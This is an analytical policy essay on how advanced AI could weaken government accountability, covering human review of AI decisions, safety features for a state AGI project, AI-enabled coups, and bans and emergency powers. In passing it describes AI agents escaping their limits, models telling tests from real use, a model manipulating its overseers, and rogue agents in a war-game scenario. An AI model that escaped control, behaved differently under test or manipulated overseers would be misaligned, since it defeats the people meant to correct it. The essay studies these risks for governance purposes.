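Auditors, legislators and citizen panels can check a government only if people inside it understand its decisions and can still change them. Officials could lose that understanding and control if they rely on AI that does their work better than they do. A different problem arises if the state builds or controls the most capable systems itself, because a few people at the top could do things that now need the cooperation of thousands.

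### Why review gets harder as AI gets better

Many rules on automated decisions rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* reports that some American states, including Maryland and Texas, are strengthening their rules for AI in government, partly through human review.

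*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three forms of oversight. A person "in the loop" approves every decision the system makes, one "on the loop" watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop" sets its aims and checks its overall results. In each case the reviewer has to understand the decisions, have time to think about them and be able to refuse.

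Understanding is the hardest of these to preserve. Suppose an official gets 90% of yes-or-no cases right, an AI system gets 99% right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in about 11% of cases, and the AI will be wrong in about one in 12 of those disagreements. An official who knows this should nearly always defer to the AI, but may have no way to tell when it is wrong. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99.9%, it will be wrong in fewer than one disagreement in 100.

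Officials also have less time to review each case. In a seven-hour day, an official can spend ten minutes on each of 42 cases. If an AI system prepares 1,000 cases a day, the official has about 25 seconds for each and ends up approving them without real scrutiny. Hiring more reviewers would restore the time but use up much of the saving from automation.

An official's legal right to reject an AI's answer may mean little in practice. If the office no longer employs anyone who can do the work without the AI, the official has nothing to put in its place. Officials who overrule a system with a better record than their own will also have to explain themselves if they are wrong, while those who follow it can blame the system.

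### How well do people review automated advice?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this worry, although few took place inside government. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits who help people apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. Some worked alone, and others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers controlled.

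| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | About 57% |
| 80–93% | About 73% |
| 96–100% | About 76% |

The chatbot helped at every level, but the caseworkers were poor at judging it. With the best version, they would have scored at least 20 points higher by copying every answer. On questions where the researchers could make the comparison, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 38% to about 20%, and on easy questions it cut accuracy by two-thirds. The correlation between how accurate caseworkers thought the chatbot was and how accurate it really was was only 0.04, or almost none. The caseworkers were not ideal reviewers, since they could not look anything up and 37% failed an attention test, but tired officials with a queue of cases may not do better.

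*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) similarly found that people doing online fact-checking gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but also made less effort when the AI seemed confident.

The mistakes that get past reviewers may also be the ones that do most harm to the person being assessed. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a mark of 5 out of 10 on work that deserved either 8 or 2. The teachers could see which answers were correct, and the researchers randomly told them that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system. When the mark was too generous, the label made no clear difference. When it was too harsh, the error left after the teachers' corrections was 22% larger under the AI label in the study's regression, although the simple averages differ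 by only about 14%. If benefits officers behaved the same way, wrongful refusals would be more likely to survive a review than wrongful payments.

Human reviewers do not reliably remove bias either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

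The best evidence on the other side is a trial with 4,681 cases in an American child protection agency, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Teams of about five social workers there decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the score, and Grimon and Mills estimate that they did better with it than the algorithm would have done alone, though the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone.

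The social workers knew details of the current allegation that the algorithm, a fairly simple statistical formula based on past records, did not use. Officials may not keep that advantage, because a system that could read the whole file and listen to the call would leave human reviewers less to add. The trial is good evidence for human review when people have information the system lacks, but weaker evidence when the system has all the information they do.

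Some ways to improve human review are cheap. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) found that reviewers corrected fewer AI errors when they had to type in the right value, and that people sceptical of AI caught more errors. A bonus payment made little difference. An agency could therefore make correcting a decision as easy as approving it, and include some sceptics among its reviewers. It could also plant known mistakes in the queue to measure how many reviewers catch, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans.

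Checking a sample of cases instead of every one would give reviewers more time for each, but the rarer the errors, the larger the sample has to be. If an AI system makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions, auditors must check about 3,000 random decisions to have a 95% chance of including even one mistake, and they still have to recognise it. Outcomes can help, as the hospital records did in the child protection trial, and so can appeals, because people who are refused a benefit know their own circumstances. Neither helps much in judging a war plan or a 20-year pension reform.

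### A state project to build AGI

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it should exist.

The proposal announces four priorities for the project but sets out only three: to keep assessing how hard it is to make very capable AI do what people intend, to stay able to abandon the race if that proves too hard, and to plan from the start for what happens after AGI. It then lists seven safety features.

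| Feature | What it would involve | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports, urgent warnings and a formal way to dissent | A US system for urgent intelligence; dissent panels in nuclear regulation |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can have a training run stopped | Cords that let Toyota workers stop a production line |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts approve large training runs and internal uses | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
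| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practices; another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Special inspectors general |
| Geopolitics division | A separate body tracks rivals and plans for crises | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey a treaty | US–Soviet monitoring of nuclear tests in 1988 |
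| Automated research plan | The board limits how far AI may speed up AI research | None given |

An employee who saw something alarming would contact a designated colleague, who would halt the training run. The project would keep that colleague away from the model so the model could not manipulate them. Extending the pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. Before each new stage, such as letting staff use a model for research, the technical team would have to present evidence that it was safe, and more than a simple majority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to produce such evidence in time for much more advanced models, and therefore expects pauses.

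A central project would have one advantage over companies, because it could set a single threshold for stopping without fearing that a commercial rival would overtake it, though it could still fear a foreign one. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the people who track other countries to be independent of those building the AI, because the builders would have a reason to exaggerate foreign progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their project less cautious.

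Review time would be a problem here too. If AI made development 30 times faster, the project might need at least 30 times as many hours of human review, so a team of 20 reviewers might have to grow to at least 600. Hastings-Woodhouse would cap the speed-up instead. That makes sense, but it would be hard to defend to a president who believed China had no cap.

The larger gap in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal is concentration of power, which it leaves mostly out of scope, though it includes a takeover by insiders among the crises to plan for. The board would judge technical safety and leave strategic uses to others, so it could approve a perfectly obedient system that a president then used against political opponents. The board's independence would also be uncertain. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a better model than an advisory panel because it can make binding decisions, but President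 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025 without giving a cause.

### A state that is too strong or too weak

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that freedom survives only where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Bullock and his co-authors warn that AGI could upset this balance by producing either a "despotic Leviathan", a state that controls everyone, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that controls very little.

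The state could become too strong because AI lets it watch people at little expense. Many laws rest on the assumption that the police will overlook small breaches. In 2022, for example, Tesla had to recall software that let cars roll slowly through stop signs, behaviour learned from human drivers, who usually get away with it. If AI reported every breach, laws that people now find tolerable could become oppressive. A few large systems controlled by very few people might also come to make government decisions.

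The state could become too weak if companies, criminals and citizens adopted AGI faster than public agencies, which have been slow to use AI so far. Officials might not be able to track what billions of AI agents were doing, and people might stop looking to government for protection it could not provide.

A stronger state would not always reduce people's freedom. Bullock and colleagues point out that American tax audits fall heavily on low-income families who claim a particular tax credit, because their returns are simple enough for a crude program to check. More capable AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich.

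The argument usefully identifies two dangers but gives no way to measure how close a country is to either. A remedy for one can also make the other worse, since police who get better AI to fight AI-assisted crime can use it to watch protesters. Both dangers could occur together if a government could monitor every citizen but had no control over the company that supplied the software.

### Could AI replace the officials who now refuse?

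The most serious worry about a state with very capable AI is that its leaders would no longer need people who might refuse to cooperate. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use such AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. Some of the argument's premises are much stronger than others.

The argument begins with the claim that rulers need many people to cooperate. Rozenshtein, a law professor, holds that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional" (quoted in a reply by DiNapoli, 2026). When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some of the soldiers sent to parliament held back, and members of parliament voted within hours to end martial law. But officials often obey. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy left office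 rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and the next official in line dismissed him. Formal limits also matter, because the South Korean soldiers' restraint would have achieved little without a parliament that could vote.

The more people an illegal plan needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse to take part or report it. If the plan needs 100 people, and each independently has a 3% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95%. If AI reduces the number of people to five, the chance falls to 14%. Real officials influence one another, so these figures are only an illustration.

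The argument also requires AI that can do the officials' work. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect AI to start replacing federal workers eventually, under this administration or a future one. It could replace analysts and clerks before soldiers, because arresting people is physical work that requires humans or robots. A leader would still need some people to use force, but AI could select the targets and write the orders, and the people carrying them out might not see the purpose.

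Davidson and colleagues fear that a leader could replace staff with AI loyal only to that leader. Forethought, which published their paper, also warns of secret loyalties that would be hard to detect. The best objection is that developers could instead build AI that follows the law and reports suspicious activity to several powerful people, as Davidson suggested on a Future of Life Institute podcast. Such a system might resist illegal orders better than human officials, because a model that refused an order in one office would refuse it in all of them. For the same reason, one bad design decision could remove every refusal at once. Somebody also has to choose the overseers, and a reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a cynical leader could appoint allies.

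Finally, other institutions would have to fail to stop it in time. Replacing a workforce takes years of contracts and budgets, which legislators can see and refuse to fund. But each step might look like an ordinary efficiency measure, and much of the work could happen inside secret agencies. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes a more gradual shift of power to the president that needs no coup. The abstract published by the Law and Technology Workshop (2025) lists causes of this shift, including emergency powers to deal with AI crises, automated enforcement of the law, AI-driven propaganda and weaker oversight of national security. Another cause is closer control of the bureaucracy. Executive Functions' *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* discusses an AI "oracle" that could apply the president's wishes across every agency.

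Some people would welcome that control, because voters elect a president and not the civil service, and officials who stall a lawful policy thwart the voters. This is a fair objection to protecting every form of bureaucratic resistance, but it does not apply to refusing illegal orders, which is the kind of refusal worth building into AI.

The loyalty premise matters most, because a capable system that reliably refused illegal orders would be much less dangerous. No government has yet replaced its officials on this scale, so the evidence is indirect. The concern is most convincing for surveillance, prosecutions and the control of records, where a leader could do great damage with little physical force.

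### Which safeguards have governments tried?

Davidson and colleagues want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, increase oversight of frontier projects and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Governments have tried most of these ideas in some form, but not with AI that could replace much of the state.

| Safeguard | Experience elsewhere | Experience with AI |
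|---|---|---|
| Separate powers inside a project | Nuclear regulators, inspectors general | Proposals only for a state AGI project |
| Logs open to courts and legislators | Court review of intelligence searches | No well-known case for frontier AI |
| Limits to lawful uses | Surveillance laws | Contract terms, which the Pentagon disputed in 2026 |
| Several suppliers | Common in defence and spaceflight | Pentagon contracts with four AI companies in 2025 |

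Separating powers is the best tested of these, and it works reasonably well when the overseers have expertise and secure jobs. In an AGI project, the people who can stop a training run should not report to anyone whose career depends on finishing it. The president's power to dismiss these overseers is the weak point, so Congress would need to give them fixed terms and the courts would need to uphold those terms.

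Logs would record who gave an AI system an order and what it did. American intelligence law offers a precedent. Officials audit the FBI's searches of a foreign-intelligence database and report to a special court. A court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches. The audits exposed the misuse only after it had happened, and a coup could be over before anyone read the logs. An executive branch could also withhold the logs, as the US government did with its framework for reviewing new models. Sending copies automatically to a court would make that harder. AI could help search them, provided it was not the system the court was checking.

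Restricting a government's AI to lawful uses protects people only as well as the law is written and interpreted. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A private company can't be relied on to protect civil liberties permanently, because it can change its policy or lose the contract. A statute that banned particular uses would bind every supplier, and developers could also train their models to refuse those uses.

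Buying AI systems from several suppliers makes it harder for a single hidden loyalty or fault to spread through the whole government. The benefit depends on how independent the systems are. If two systems are each wrong in 1% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 0.01% of cases. If they learned the same mistakes from similar data, the figure could be close to 1%. Competition can also weaken limits on use, because a government that dislikes one company's conditions can turn to another that sets fewer.

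A centralised AGI project would give up most of this protection because it is meant to bring frontier development under one authority. The government could keep part of the protection by paying a separate team, with its own model and a different chain of command, to check the main system's work.

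## Can adaptive governance cope with very fast progress or harm that cannot be undone?

A second team with its own model is useful only if someone can still correct the fault it finds. All adaptive governance depends on correction of this kind, and the main objection to it is that some mistakes with AI may leave no chance to correct them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Adaptive governance improves rules by learning from errors.
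2. Some errors with advanced AI may be irreversible, or may do their damage before institutions can act.
3. Learning from such an error comes too late to prevent the damage.
4. A government therefore needs something more than adaptation.

### Must a government wait for an error?

Officials can also learn from tests, near misses and forecasts. London's flood planners brought the decision on the Thames Barrier forward by ten years without waiting for a flood. When AI agents escaped their limits in the summer of 2026, British ministers responded by promising a reporting duty, before anything worse had happened. But officials can only learn this way if they can see and trust the warning signs, and models are getting better at telling a test from real use, which makes test results harder to trust.

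*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which people could regain control of an AI system at extreme cost from those in which they never could. Emergency teams can help with the first kind, but only precautions taken beforehand, such as limiting what an AI system can attack, would help with the second. No publicly known incident has put an AI system permanently beyond human control, so concern about the second kind is based on reasoning and on smaller failures.

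Governments may well get some warning of a loss of control over AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* predicts that this would happen "gradually, and then suddenly", and probably not overnight. In that case, governments would have time to prepare but might not know how much.

### How quickly can governments act?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, reports that they will now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to AI built into other products. The delay is partly meant to give companies time to get the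 technical standards and guidelines they need to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

The EU passed the delay much faster. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The same amendment bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, so the EU needed little more than a year to add a prohibition to an existing law.

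| Action | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| EU proposes the AI Act and brings it into force | April 2021 – August 2024 | 39 months |
| EU waits to apply the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2024 – December 2027 | 40 months |
| EU amends the Act to delay those rules | November 2025 – July 2026 | 8 months |
| UK minister reports escaped AI agents, then promises a reporting duty | 7 September – 12 October 2026 | 35 days |
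| US government imposes export controls on two AI models, then lets them return | 12 June – 1 July 2026 | 19 days |
| UK ministers put a ban on seven synthetic opioids before Parliament, and it takes effect | 10–11 June 2026 | 1 day |

At the recent pace measured by METR, AI time horizons grow nearly fivefold in eight months and by about a quarter in 35 days. New legislation is too slow to keep up, but governments can act within days when they already have the power to do so. In the drugs case, an expert council had reported rising deaths. According to UK Parliament, the Home Office judged the normal procedure too slow and used an urgent one, which allows a ban to start before Parliament votes on it.

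Acting quickly can cause problems too, as when the American export controls cut off the American public as well as foreigners. Laws that let governments act quickly also don't help until somebody notices the harm, as the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal showed.

The objection to adaptive governance therefore applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. It is strongest where harm cannot be undone and warning is poor, or where a government would have to pass a law before it could respond.

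### When is it worth waiting?

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to build on a natural area. They showed that when a choice cannot be undone and people will know more later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, now usually called option value.

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company publish the weights of a powerful model. If the model is safe, it will bring benefits worth 10 this year and 50 in later years. If it is dangerous, it will cost 100, and the chance of that is 20%. These numbers are invented. The expected values are:

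- publish now: 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = 28;
- wait a year, find out whether the model is dangerous, and publish only if it is safe: 0.8 × 50 = 40;
- wait a year, learn nothing, and publish anyway: 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20.

Publishing now looks worthwhile on average. If the chance that a year's research will settle the question is *r*, waiting a year is worth 20 + 20*r*, which is better than publishing now only when *r* is above 40%. A pause in which nobody does the research would therefore be worse than publishing now.

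The same reasoning can favour going ahead when the decision is reversible. Suppose the chance that the model is dangerous is still 20%, but the company keeps the weights and offers the model through its own servers, so the government can have a dangerous model withdrawn after it has done harm worth only 5. Allowing it at once is then worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 5 = 47, more than waiting.

Restrictions can also be hard to reverse. Germany began closing its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshay Jha estimated that pollution from the fossil fuels burned instead killed about 1,100 more people a year. Once operators had started to dismantle the plants, a later government could not easily restart them. A ban on some kinds of AI research might also be hard to undo, because it might scatter a country's researchers, and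 this is a reason to learn more before imposing one.

Waiting is also less useful to a country that cannot stop others from going ahead. If Britain delays a model and a company abroad publishes a similar one, Britain faces the danger anyway.

### Should governments ban superintelligence?

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to the Prime Minister to support it (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). They also wanted him to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Bills from backbench MPs very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

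The campaign group ControlAI has published a draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. It defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards such a system could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Some supporters of a ban want it to last only until somebody shows that superintelligence is safe, but the draft has no procedure for lifting the ban, so Parliament would have to change the law.

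The case for acting this early is that a limit is easier to agree on before anyone has invested in crossing it. In a January debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer cited Mary Warnock's committee, which in 1984 proposed a ban on experiments on human embryos more than 14 days old. Scientists could not then keep an embryo alive for nearly that long, and did not come close to the limit until 2016. A ban on superintelligence could also be lifted later, but if the technology could do permanent harm, a decision to build it might be irreversible.

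But nobody has a reliable test for how close an AI system is to superintelligence, whereas anyone can count 14 days. ControlAI's draft deals with this by also restricting what it calls precursors. It would criminalise pursuing AI that does a substantial part of AI research without a person approving each stage. Companies are already moving towards such AI, so the ban could affect Google DeepMind in London long before superintelligence existed. Waiting is also of little use if nobody learns anything in the meantime, and the draft could hold back safety research that relied on automated AI research.

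The most serious difficulty is that the draft covers only activity in the UK, while most frontier developers are elsewhere. Its supporters know this, and the draft would oblige ministers to seek a worldwide ban and hold at least two international meetings a year. Sobel argues that delaying those talks raises the chance that people will be unable to control AI. This argument is reasonable, but it implies that the British ban would matter mostly as a way to persuade other countries. An American law would have a more direct effect. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describes a proposal for one, which would also pause the development of advanced AI.

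British ministers have moved closer to the campaigners' view of the danger without backing their call for a ban. In January a minister told the Lords that people still debated what superintelligence was and whether anyone could achieve it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). By 30 November Andy Burnham was warning of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could build itself without human control. The Prime Minister's Office announced that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 but did not mention a ban.

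### Should governments prepare for an emergency now?

People who doubt that a ban would work can still want a government to be ready for its failure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran from spring 2025, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyber attack on vehicles, drones, power and water had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, investigators traced it to uncontrolled AI agents that had spread around the world.

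The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on who or what was behind the attack. They thought the United States should prepare for further aggression, perhaps around Taiwan, if it was China, but wanted China's urgent help in locking down networks if it was a rogue AI system. A fast response based on the wrong guess could start a war, so speed alone would not make a government safer.

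Some steps made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting essential services and isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached. Participants also wanted backup systems, a way to shut down particular machines and a private channel to Beijing. Many thought the country lacked the means to respond, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread so widely.

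An exercise like this can show what experienced people would find missing in a crisis, but not how likely the crisis is. RAND wrote the loss of control into the scenario, and only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* found that, without agreed thresholds for declaring a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they faced instead of responding.

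In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience made 34 proposals for filling such gaps in Britain. Gevao summarises the main ones in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. In a crisis, ministers could demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and the leading ones would take part in regular exercises. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the proposals, told TIME that ministers might otherwise find their levers "not really attached to anything" when they needed to act within hours.

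*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) suggests how a government could get earlier warning. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to explain why the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened that explanation would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. This would catch near misses as well as disasters. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

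Emergency powers are dangerous too, because ministers can misuse them or keep them too long. A House of Lords committee found that the government had "misrepresented" the law several times in its public messages during the pandemic, according to Local Government Lawyer's *UK Government "misrepresented" the law and eluded parliamentary oversight*. ControlAI's draft bill would let a minister stop a company's AI work for six months at a time, and renew the order by giving Parliament reasons, without a vote. Britain's general emergency law has a stronger check, because regulations made under it lapse within 30 days unless ministers make new ones. An AI law could copy that limit and still let ministers act within hours.

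Plans can also fail because nobody has practised them. Britain prepared for the Second World War with a War Book, a set of instructions for every department, which officials had maintained since 1911. Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* draws on a civil servant's memoirs to show that it was a mistake to assume people who had never seen the book could simply put it into effect. An AI plan that officials keep secret and never rehearse would have the same weakness.

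### Will change be gradual enough for resilience to work?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a sudden AI emergency of this kind is unlikely. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between what AI can do in a laboratory, the products companies build with it, and how fast people adopt those products. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where dangerous mistakes give organisations good reason to be careful.

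This view supports resilience, which means preparing many parts of society to limit and recover from harm. For example, a model may be unable to tell whether an email it is writing is part of a fraud, but the recipient's email provider can still block it. This kind of protection works against any model, including one with published weights. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restricting AI to a few trusted developers would concentrate power and create a single point of failure. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also argues for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy, to help a country compete.

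The US federal government's slow adoption of AI fits their account, but the agents of summer 2026 fit it less well because they reached real computer systems during testing and development, before any customer had adopted them. Procurement rules also do not slow criminals, and reports of AI-assisted attacks in Britain rose sharply in November.

In a follow-up essay in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that by "normal" they did not mean that AI's effects would be small or predictable. Two months later they published a joint statement with some of the people who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Both sides agreed that AGI in a strong sense would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon, and that governments should watch for AI secretly accelerating its own development. Their main disagreement is therefore about whether and when such systems will arrive.

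### Should early rules stay light?

Governments that want light rules stress the benefits lost through delay. In February a minister told the Lords that Britain would legislate where necessary but "without stifling innovation", according to Parallel Parliament. If AI speeds up the discovery of medicines, some patients will die because a rule held it back, and that harm cannot be undone either. Early rules may also be bad. The EU wrote detailed duties for high-risk systems and then had to postpone them, partly because companies lacked the standards they needed to comply.

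Starting with a light rule is safe only if the government can tighten it in time, and the AI Act's long timetable is a reason to doubt that it can. The case for starting light is good for uses that a regulator can stop after a bad result, such as a tool that drafts letters. It is much weaker for publishing the weights of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because published weights cannot be recalled.

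The burden of a rule also depends on what it requires. A duty to report incidents, or to let officials test a model, takes some of a company's time but need not keep a product off the market. It can also provide the knowledge that makes it worthwhile to wait before adopting stricter rules. Someone who opposes heavy regulation could reasonably support both duties.

### Which facts divide the four positions?

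| Question | Ban | Emergency powers | Resilience | Light rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would a serious failure leave time to recover? | Probably not | Perhaps, if plans are ready | Usually | Usually |
| Must AI spread widely before it can do great harm? | No | No | Mostly | Mostly |
| Could countries enforce a ban on one another? | Yes, with a treaty | Perhaps not | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Can governments tighten rules in time? | No | Only with powers in place | Often | Yes |

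The table gives typical answers, though individual supporters differ. The positions can also overlap, since ControlAI's draft includes emergency powers and a duty to exercise the plans every six months.

Evidence could change some of these answers. A serious failure that began inside a laboratory and gave little warning would be strong evidence against the gradual view. If defenders kept containing escaped agents as the agents became more capable, the case for a ban would weaken. A successful international inspection of data centres would make a treaty more believable. Ministers could find out how fast they can act by running an unannounced exercise. It is much harder to learn in advance whether people could regain control of a system far more capable than any they have tested.
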